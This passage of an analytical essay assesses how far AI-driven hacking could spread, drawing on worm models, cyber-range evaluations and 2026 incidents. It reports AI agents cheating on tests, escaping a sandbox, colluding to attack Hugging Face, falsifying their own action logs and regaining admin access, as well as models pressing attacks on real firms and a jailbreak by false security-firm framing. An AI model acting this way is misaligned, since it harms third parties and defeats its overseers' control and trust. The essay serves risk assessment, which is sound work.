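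An attacker can also use more than one flaw. In the imaginary world, each flaw works on 24% of the reachable computers (40% that run the program, times 60% unpatched). If an attacker has n flaws in different programs, and they are independent of each other, the share of all computers it can infect is

0.5 × (1 − 0.76ⁿ).

This share is 12% with one flaw, 37% with five, 47% with ten, and just under 50% with twenty. Variety and slow patching together protect most computers against one flaw, but almost none of the reachable ones against twenty. Separating networks remains much more effective against many flaws. However many such flaws the attacker has, it can't get past 50% without some other way in, such as a technician's infected laptop.

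The formula requires the flaws to be independent. If all twenty were in the same program, which 40% of computers run, the attacker could never get more than 20% of the total. Owners who install one patch promptly also tend to install the others, so a well-run network might escape all twenty. However, AI systems have become much better at finding flaws, and this skill affects n more directly than any other part of the formula.

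### Keeping the machines

An attacker who wants permanent control has to keep access to the computers after the worm has spread. The standard equation doesn't show whether they could, because it assumes that an infected machine stays infected forever.

If owners instead cleaned and patched 10% of the remaining infected machines each day, half would still be infected after about a week, and 1% after about six weeks. Cleaning the machines without patching them would do almost nothing to reduce the number infected. In the earlier example, with K at 2 per hour and nearly every other machine infected, a cleaned computer would catch the worm again after about half an hour on average.

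Code Red fell between these cases. A patch existed before the worm did, but the worm still came back every month for the rest of 2001, and Staniford and colleagues didn't know why it grew stronger each time. Code Red exploited only one flaw, though. An AI that kept finding new ones could return to patched machines, but it would keep them only if it found flaws faster than people fixed them. People could also disconnect the machines, and then new flaws wouldn't let the AI back in.

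### Shared components

In the formula for many flaws, each flaw is in a different program. But if most of the world's computers depend on the same thing, one flaw can be enough.

Suppose a city's hospital, water company and power company each have a 1% chance of losing all their computers in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three happen in the same year is one in a million. If all three depend on a single component that has a 1% chance of failing that year and taking their computers down with it, the chance of losing all three at once is at least one in a hundred. Common-mode failures like this can therefore make a society much more likely to lose several essential services at the same time.

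Update channels may be a more dangerous shared component than operating systems. A worm has to search for its victims, whereas a software company already has a connection to every customer and permission to change their machines. The spread equation doesn't apply to updates, since an update can reach every customer at nearly the same time. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed millions of Windows computers. NotPetya, one of the destructive worms of 2017, first spread through the updates of a Ukrainian accounting program.

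Cloud providers concentrate risk in a similar way, because an intruder who controlled one provider's management systems could affect thousands of companies. Concentration also helps defenders. One provider's engineers can patch all those companies' servers in a night, and a software maker can send a repair through the same channel that carried the fault. These fixes only work while the defenders still control the channel and the customers' machines can still receive updates.

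### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it, may be the most widely shared component. Computers with different operating systems often rely on the same few methods. Many also use cryptography to check that an update comes from the software's maker. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a press release in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that critical infrastructure and "nearly every other facet of modern technology" depend on cryptography.

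On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies had reported them to the US government and restricted access to the findings. According to their joint statement, the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public. They also don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which NIST chose because they should withstand future quantum computers.

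The December findings go further than earlier results because they affect methods in use, though neither company has named those methods. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks that affected no system in use. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators of classified and military systems to remove several methods, including some widely used to secure websites and sign software. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the guidance doesn't describe these methods as broken or weakened, and that none of them is approved for such systems anyway.

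Outside experts interpret the evidence differently. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that one very common method was "broken", while a former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the warnings. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) thinks the public wording isn't enough to tell which methods are affected. Cryptographers call a method "broken" when an attack takes less work than its designers promised, even if the attack is still impractical for almost anyone.

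In the worst case, if an AI could easily break a cryptographic method that most of the internet uses, variety in software would offer much less protection. The AI could read a great deal of private traffic and perhaps pass off its own programs as genuine updates, which would greatly help it spread widely and stay hidden. It would still have to get its messages to the machines, and equipment with no connection would be as hard to reach as before. It would also still need to learn how a particular water plant works, and how to stop a crew from closing a valve by hand.

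The disclosures are therefore evidence about how a break-in could spread, and about how an AI could secretly read everything, more than about mass death. They show that AI can find flaws in something nearly everyone uses. The companies that ran the models reported these flaws, and a replacement already existed. A rogue AI would have no reason to report a flaw, and might have years to use it before anyone else found it.

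Replacing cryptography takes a long time, even with a warning. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to new cryptography by the first half of 2027, but an executive order in June 2026 gave US agencies until 2035 to finish. Soghoian worries that a rushed change could take down important systems even without an attacker. Old control equipment will probably be among the last to change, and some of it may need new hardware.

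## Tests of how well AI systems hack and defend

The formulas for worms take the number of flaws as given. Researchers directly test how many flaws an AI can find, and whether it can use them to take over an organisation's whole network. Much of the best public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked AI hacking skills since 2023. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models of 2024 could barely complete beginner-level tasks. By December 2026, two OpenAI models were taking over a well-secured simulated company network in every attempt they finished.

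### How a cyber range test works

The simplest hacking tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level challenges, which no model could do a year earlier. But each challenge tests only a few skills, while a real intruder has to move from one computer to another until it reaches something valuable.

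Testers can measure this on a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a small company's network, in which experts have planted a chain of weaknesses. The AI starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI thinks this would take a person about 20 hours. The AI gets no human help, but there are no security staff to stop it, and it isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

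Testers count how many steps the AI completes and how many of its attempts reach the end. Reaching the end is much harder than completing any one step. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, an AI that succeeded at each with probability p would finish with probability p³². This is 3% if p is 90%, 27% if p is 96%, and 72% if p is 99%. Real steps vary in difficulty, and an AI can often retry one, but the calculation shows why a slightly more reliable model can finish a range much more often.

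Testers also limit each attempt, usually by capping the number of tokens (fragments of words) that the model can read and write. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. In work with Irregular, a company that tests AI hacking, AISI found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than testers usually allow. So when a model fails, it may be only because it reached the limit.

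### From a weak network to a hardened one

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, a few weeks later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so some of the improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview may be luck.

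AISI increasingly sees hacking skill as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, an early AGI that was very good at writing code would probably be very good at hacking too, even if nobody had trained it to hack.

AISI also estimates how quickly this skill is growing, based on how long human experts need for the tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt, so this set of tasks is now too easy to measure how good the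 best models are.

AISI therefore built harder ranges. It spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. This time, nobody planted a way in. The models were given one objective, to gain administrative control of the research computers, and no other guidance.

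AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The times and costs in the last two rows below come from *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

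| Range | Model | Successful runs | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended company) | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | not given |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | not given |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not given |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | not given |
| Zero Energy (hardened company) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 |
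| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times in a row on Zero Energy, which is unlikely to be luck. If its true success rate under these conditions were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The conditions favoured the models, though. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse to hack. This matters a lot for what the public can do with the models, but not much for a rogue AI, which might have no such safeguards. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons, and the computers lacked any patches released since September.

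A more important problem was a mistake in the network's setup, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines around them. Zero Energy is therefore better evidence of how well models can take over a network from a good starting position than of how well they can get in from outside. But real networks have mistakes too, and finding them is a large part of what hackers do.

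In July, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. Cheating can be hard to tell from skill in these tests, since a hacker is supposed to find ways in that nobody intended. The difference matters when a shortcut exists only because the network is a test, because the model's success then doesn't show that it could break into a real company's network.

Zero Energy is also smaller and simpler than most real networks. It has no cloud services, no employees using it, and none of the old equipment that real companies accumulate. Old equipment would probably make an attack easier, but cloud services might make it harder, because the attacker would also have to deal with systems that a large provider runs and monitors.

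### Attacks on defended networks and on many at once

Zero Energy's computers had automatic protection software, but no person or AI was watching for an attack. A real security team might notice something within 15 hours and disconnect the machines. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the NCSC in March 2026 considered attacks by the models of the time noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a June paper that introduced an open set of ranges, similarly found that models left warning signs when they faced defences. It also found that the models' results varied a lot between runs and that the models struggled with long attacks.

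Those findings are about older models. The GPT-6 models have clearly become much better at long attacks, but they may or may not have become harder to detect. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends testing models against active defenders, which would help settle this. How much stealth matters depends on the AI's goal. An AI trying only to infect as many machines as possible in ten minutes doesn't need it, but one trying to stay hidden for years does.

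A range also tests one network at a time, so it can't show whether attackers or defenders would learn faster in a campaign against many companies. If each attack cost $168 regardless of the others, attacking 10,000 companies as secure as Zero Energy would cost about $1.7 million, which a criminal gang or an AI with stolen money could easily afford. In practice, the attacks would affect each other. Security firms that detected the first few hundred could warn their other customers, and the attacker could reuse whatever worked. RAND saw one model save time and money by using the progress that a different model had made on the same system.

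Tests on real products fill part of this gap. Irregular runs a set of challenges called FrontierCyber, in which models look for zero-days in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". So in late 2026 one of the strongest models could often hack real products, but not all of them.

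OpenAI rates both GPT-6 models as "Critical" for hacking, its highest level of concern, and AISI said that its own results support this rating. OpenAI gives a model this rating if it can either find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is mostly evidence of the second ability. The first would matter more for hacking the internet, because an AI with it could break into many different systems, including ones that people's lives depend on.

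### A simulated industrial plant

AISI's range Cooling Tower bears most directly on the second link, physical harm. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete it. The model got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers, so AISI warned that the failure didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete the range.

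This is a low score for such a short chain. If one again assumes equal, independent steps, finishing seven steps 30% of the time requires a success rate of about 84% per step. The same version of the model finished the 32 steps of The Last Ones 60% of the time, which requires about 98.4%, so it failed about ten times as often per step on Cooling Tower. This comparison is crude, since AISI may have divided one attack into larger steps than the other, but it suggests that a model that is good at hacking offices isn't necessarily as good at hacking plants. It also suggests that a modest improvement would let a model finish Cooling Tower most of the time.

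Like The Last Ones, Cooling Tower is small and has no defenders. It simulates only one plant, and practising on it wouldn't teach an AI how another one works. Nothing breaks in a simulation, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how much damage the AI could do to real pumps, or how long a crew would take to get them running by hand. Cooling Tower is evidence that an AI can reach the controls of a simple plant, which is necessary but not sufficient for physical harm through hacking.

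### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Finding a vulnerability is a different skill from exploiting it (using it to an attacker's advantage). For example, an AI might notice that a program mishandles very long file names but not know how to use this to take control of the computer. The research group Epoch AI examined both skills in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence.

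Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index of exploitation ability. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally good, partly because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests.

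Epoch AI had no good benchmark for finding flaws, so it counted the vulnerabilities that 21 major organisations disclosed. The number of serious ones was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But companies were also spending far more on looking for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was perhaps as good as an elite human researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier AIs were already very good. Mythos Preview's clearest advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

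Finding flaws and exploiting them are both skills that affect how far a break-in could spread. In the formula for an attacker with n flaws, a flaw counts toward n only if the attacker can exploit it. Software makers and their critics have long lists of flaws that seemed too hard to exploit to need a quick fix. An AI much better at exploiting flaws can increase n by working through those lists, even if it finds no new ones.

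### How long the best abilities stay restricted

Anthropic didn't release Mythos Preview to the public in April. But other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run on their own hardware and modify to remove safeguards. Nobody can recall such a model or switch off every copy.

AISI found that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on hacking, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar estimate. *Sovereign by necessity?*, published in August, states that the ability to take over a weakly defended company network without human help is no longer limited to a few closed models.

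If the gap stayed at 4 to 7 months, then by about the middle of 2027 someone could download a model that beats Zero Energy. AISI warns against extrapolating like this, because its comparison doesn't show whether open-weight developers will match the most recent jumps. Still, a lag of months seems more likely than one of many years. This makes the hypothesis harder to dismiss, because someone could deliberately start an AI that tries to hack the internet, and it wouldn't have to escape from a careful company first. The lag also gives defenders a rough deadline for fixing the vulnerabilities that the best closed models can find.

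### Project Glasswing and the flood of patches

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a few major technology companies so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. It also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls the project a "differential access program".

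Epoch AI's review also draws on reports from several of these partners. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said the leading models had done a year's worth of attack testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. These companies know their own software well, but a count of the flaws found so far doesn't show how many remain.

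Mythos Preview's results were less impressive on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. It reported five problems, but four were false alarms and the other was a minor flaw. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. People had already checked curl unusually thoroughly, partly with other AIs, so there may have been few flaws left to find. If so, thorough checking could eventually leave other software with few flaws too.

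Defenders became busier. In November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that major companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month in its core alone. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. That is some evidence that defenders have gained more so far, but attackers could also be a few months behind.

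Fixing most flaws may do little to stop an attacker who can use many. In the imaginary world of a billion computers, half are on networks that a worm can reach. An attacker with 50 usable flaws in different programs could infect 50% of all computers. If defenders fixed 40 of those flaws first, the attacker could still infect 47%. If they fixed all but one, it could infect 12%. To benefit much, defenders have to fix nearly all the flaws or keep the attacker from reaching the machines.

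### Proving that software is secure

Formal verification can remove nearly all flaws of a given kind from a program. Engineers state precisely what the program must never do and prove mathematically that it can't do it. A simple, well-tested program called a proof checker confirms every step, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof. Until recently, this took so much expert labour that hardly anyone did it. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

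In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with a company called Theorem. A library is code that many programs share, so a proof about one library can protect all the programs that use it. Claude had to fix bugs in some of the libraries before the property it was trying to prove was true.

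These proofs show that AI can help defenders without having to find flaws faster than attackers do. But each proof covers only the property that someone wrote down, and sometimes only inputs up to a certain size. A program that has been proven never to crash can still give the wrong person access. A proof that a program carries out a cryptographic method correctly also wouldn't help if the method's mathematics is weak. And 123 libraries are a tiny fraction of the world's software, though engineers could presumably repeat the process wherever they have the code.

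### Who benefits first

Defenders have some advantages, because they can read, change and test their own code before anyone attacks. But they also have to keep their organisations running. In September 2026, Dave Chismon, a senior technology official at the NCSC, argued that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so attacks would probably grow while automated defences struggled to keep up. He started from a security researcher's maxim that "all offensive problems are technical problems" (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

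Defenders are also limited by who is allowed to change their systems. An attacker whose AI crashes a hospital's computer by mistake can try another hospital, but if Eastvale's own AI crashes a computer while installing a patch, the nurses lose their patient records. The managers will therefore want somebody to check the AI's work first, which makes the defence slower even if both sides use the same model. Chismon's argument supports Hanson's and Schneier's expectation that attackers will benefit first, although it concerns how organisations behave now, and managers may trust AI more after a few years of experience or a serious attack.

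Patching shows the delay most clearly. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to install patches within hours. The time for which a known flaw stays open has two parts:

time open = time for the maker to write a patch + time for the owner to install it

AI can greatly shorten the time it takes to write a patch, but often not the time it takes to install it. Suppose a maker needs 60 days to write a patch. Eastvale installs patches on its laptops 7 days after release, but it updates the computers that control its ventilation only during maintenance, on average 180 days after release. If AI lets the maker write the patch in one day, the laptops' flaws stay unpatched for 8 days instead of 67, which is 88% less time, and the ventilation system's flaws for 181 days instead of 240,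 which is 25% less.

This assumes that the ventilation system's maker still writes patches. For equipment running since the 1990s, the maker may have closed, or nobody may have the original code, which makes the software much harder to repair or verify. The machine may also be too slow to run modern security software. Unlike laptops, many of these systems operate pumps, breakers and other equipment that can hurt people.

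Being unusual also protects such equipment less once an AI can study it with little effort. NCSC's *Cyber chief* attributes longstanding weaknesses that AI can find in British organisations to "tech on the cheap", and predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

Owners can protect a machine they can't patch by disconnecting it from the internet, putting a newer device in front of it that blocks unexpected commands, or keeping a crew that knows how to run it by hand. Eastvale could disconnect its ventilation controls in an afternoon if someone was willing to go to the basement to adjust them.

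## AI systems that broke into real networks in 2025 and 2026

Cyber ranges simulate the networks of fictional companies, usually with nobody defending them. In 2026, AI models also broke into the networks of real companies with customers and staff, mostly because tests of the models' hacking skills went wrong. Nobody designed these break-ins as experiments, so there is no reliable count of failed attempts.

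### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and didn't plan to release. In each exercise, an agent (a copy of the model that works on a task by itself) gets a program with a known vulnerability and has to exploit that vulnerability to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other.

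Many of the exercises were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that in 30–40% of the programs, the intended vulnerability doesn't lead to the flag. Agents stuck on these exercises looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another. Agents then exploited a zero-day in software inside the test environment and got onto the internet.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models and datasets.

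The agents were trying to cheat on their test. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags, but they predicted that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them. Hundreds of them therefore hacked Hugging Face to look for information about this scorer. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read the records, so an agent could have got full marks by handing in the calculated flag.

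Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's own timeline, which covers about 17,600 recorded actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds for four and a half days. The agents first prepared on other people's computers. They then spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*.

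According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets, copied four private collections of source code, and took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to the hacking exercises.

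### How the attack ended

Hugging Face detected the attack itself, helped by an AI system that sorts through security alerts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the flaws the attackers had used and revoked the stolen credentials. It locked the agents out on 13 July and had rebuilt the compromised machines by 16 July. It was still replacing other credentials as a precaution. The company lost secrets and a lot of staff time, but it found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models or datasets on its website.

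Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but they refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

The attack was also already dying down when Hugging Face locked the agents out. Many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, had stopped running at the same moment, at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably stopped them, since the agents hadn't mentioned running out of budget. It's therefore unclear how the attack would have gone if the full group had kept running for another week.

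OpenAI took much longer to notice. Its monitoring raised an alert about agents in an ExploitGym test on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. The responders took the service offline, fixed the flaw and let testing resume two days later. On 17 July, after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI didn't work out that its own models might be responsible until 20 July, 12 days after they first reached the internet.

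By then agents had also broken into OpenAI's own research systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. On 23 July they reported that they had shut down everything using that family of research models. They later found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. The last shutdown came ten days after the alert, even though OpenAI owned the computers, had the records and could switch off the models.

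### Cooperation and concealment

When Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity, he assumes that many copies of an AI would work together against people. In this case they started to do so within hours, although OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board around the peak of the attack joined in. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts at the exercise, because the results would help the others.

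The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's servers, and a third vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered the email manipulative. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

This is evidence for Karnofsky's assumption, but the agents were all trying to beat the same test, and OpenAI had trained the research model to work well with other agents. AIs built by rival companies for different purposes might not cooperate as readily.

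The evidence on concealment is also mixed. At least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed to falsify small parts of them. Those that explained why said they were trying to fool the imaginary scorer. The agents often thought about how to get past automatic security checks. They rarely wrote about hiding from people, though one gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description.

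Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do much of the analysis. They admit that the model made mistakes and may have been too charitable to the agents, and they can't rule out that it lied. Their finding that hundreds of agents cooperated is hard to doubt because they also checked it against the messages, but their finding that agents hardly ever tried to deceive humans is less certain.

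### The Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. In each case, the instructions described a fictional scenario with a hidden flag and stated that the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected.

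Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the model also deleted some records. It recognised that the company was real but carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes. Fifteen real systems installed and ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems automatically removed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. The model hadn't chosen this company or known that it existed, which illustrates on a small scale the danger of shared software channels.

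An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it identified the company as real. It may have stopped by chance, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, but by September it thought that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. METR has agreed to investigate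 independently, which is important because Anthropic is otherwise judging its own product.

Less is known about the other companies' incidents. In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test (Reuters, *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*, 2026). *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) cites a source who said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed the company's internal systems. Google's Gemini models broke into three companies in May, apparently without taking any information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026). Both companies' models seem to have been doing their assigned exercises, but it's unclear whether any of them tried to hide anything.

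The Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents all involved the same testing company, Irregular, so they are not independent evidence that AIs are escaping widely. They look more like a shared failure, in which three developers relied on one supplier to keep their models off the internet. The Hugging Face case is different because the agents had to break out.

### When people direct the AI

People have also used AI to break into networks deliberately. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got around Claude's safeguards partly by telling it that it worked for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important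 decisions in each attack.

Only a handful of the attacks succeeded. Claude also falsely claimed to have working credentials and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results, which slowed them down. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days investigating it and banning the accounts involved.

That was with 2025 models. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a criminal campaign that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. People broke into the first organisation and set up the agents, which then dealt with technical problems on their own.

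These cases are weaker evidence about rogue AI, because people supplied the goal and much of the judgement. But they show that an AI can attack real networks without escaping human control, if someone tells it to.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Organisations reached | Physical effects | Time to detection | Time to removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models, July 2026 | Hugging Face, plus customers' accounts at two other services | None known | At most about 2½ days for Hugging Face, 12 days for OpenAI | Locked out of Hugging Face on 13 July; last model version shut down on 29 July |
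| Anthropic's four incidents, 2026 | Three in the first three incidents, others in the fourth | None known | Up to about 7 months | Each run ended after 10–34 hours of work |
| Meta's model, 2026 | One | None known | Not given | Not given |
| Google's models, May 2026 | Three | None known | Not given | Not given |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | About 30 targeted, a handful entered | None known | Not given | About 10 days after detection |

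The accidental cases reached roughly a dozen organisations in total, not counting those whose computers briefly ran Claude's package. That is tiny compared with the internet, or even with the 75,000 machines infected by the Slammer worm. But unlike Slammer, which could do only one thing, these models adapted to each network they entered.

The lack of detection is more worrying. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had noticed the break-in. The models had used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords, and Anthropic found no sign that they had tried to hide. If one of them had entered Eastvale's network while looking for a flag, it could have read the patient records without the nurses or managers ever knowing.

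### What the cases say about a larger attack

AI models can now break into real companies without human help. At Hugging Face, a technology company with its own AI-based detection, the agents got administrator-level access within a day. This showed that success on a cyber range can carry over to a company with real defenders, which people could reasonably doubt before July 2026. The agents used models that were weaker at hacking than the best models of December. GPT-5.6 Sol, which later failed every attempt at AISI's hardest range, reproduced part of the attack, although the research model carried out most of it.

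Some people therefore see the incident as a warning of much worse to come. The Planned Obsolescence essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators, describes it as a major warning shot and possibly the last. In a 2026 letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester's office warned that a more capable model might compromise critical infrastructure or financial systems.

It is reassuring that every case stayed small and caused no known physical harm, but defenders were only partly responsible for ending the attacks. Most of Hugging Face's attackers had already stopped when the company locked out the rest, and Claude's attacks ended when the runs finished or the model stopped trying. PyPI's automatic removal of the malicious package within an hour is a better example of a successful defence.

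The lack of physical harm is weak evidence about whether these models could cause it, because none of them is known to have tried. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Even if the agents could have destroyed everything on Hugging Face's servers, they probably wouldn't have, because that wouldn't have helped them pass their test. The fact that they didn't is therefore hardly evidence about whether they could have, and it's even weaker evidence about whether they could damage power stations or water plants, which the models weren't looking for.

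The agents' lack of a destructive motive limits what pessimists can conclude just as much. Administrator access to a company's servers would let an AI delete a lot of data, but to do lasting damage it would also have to find the backups and get past the people who restore them. The agents never had to do this. Destroying data is also much easier to notice than quietly reading it, so Hugging Face's staff might have responded to a hostile attack on Saturday afternoon. Models will break rules to finish a task, but that doesn't show that they would pursue an aim that requires killing people.

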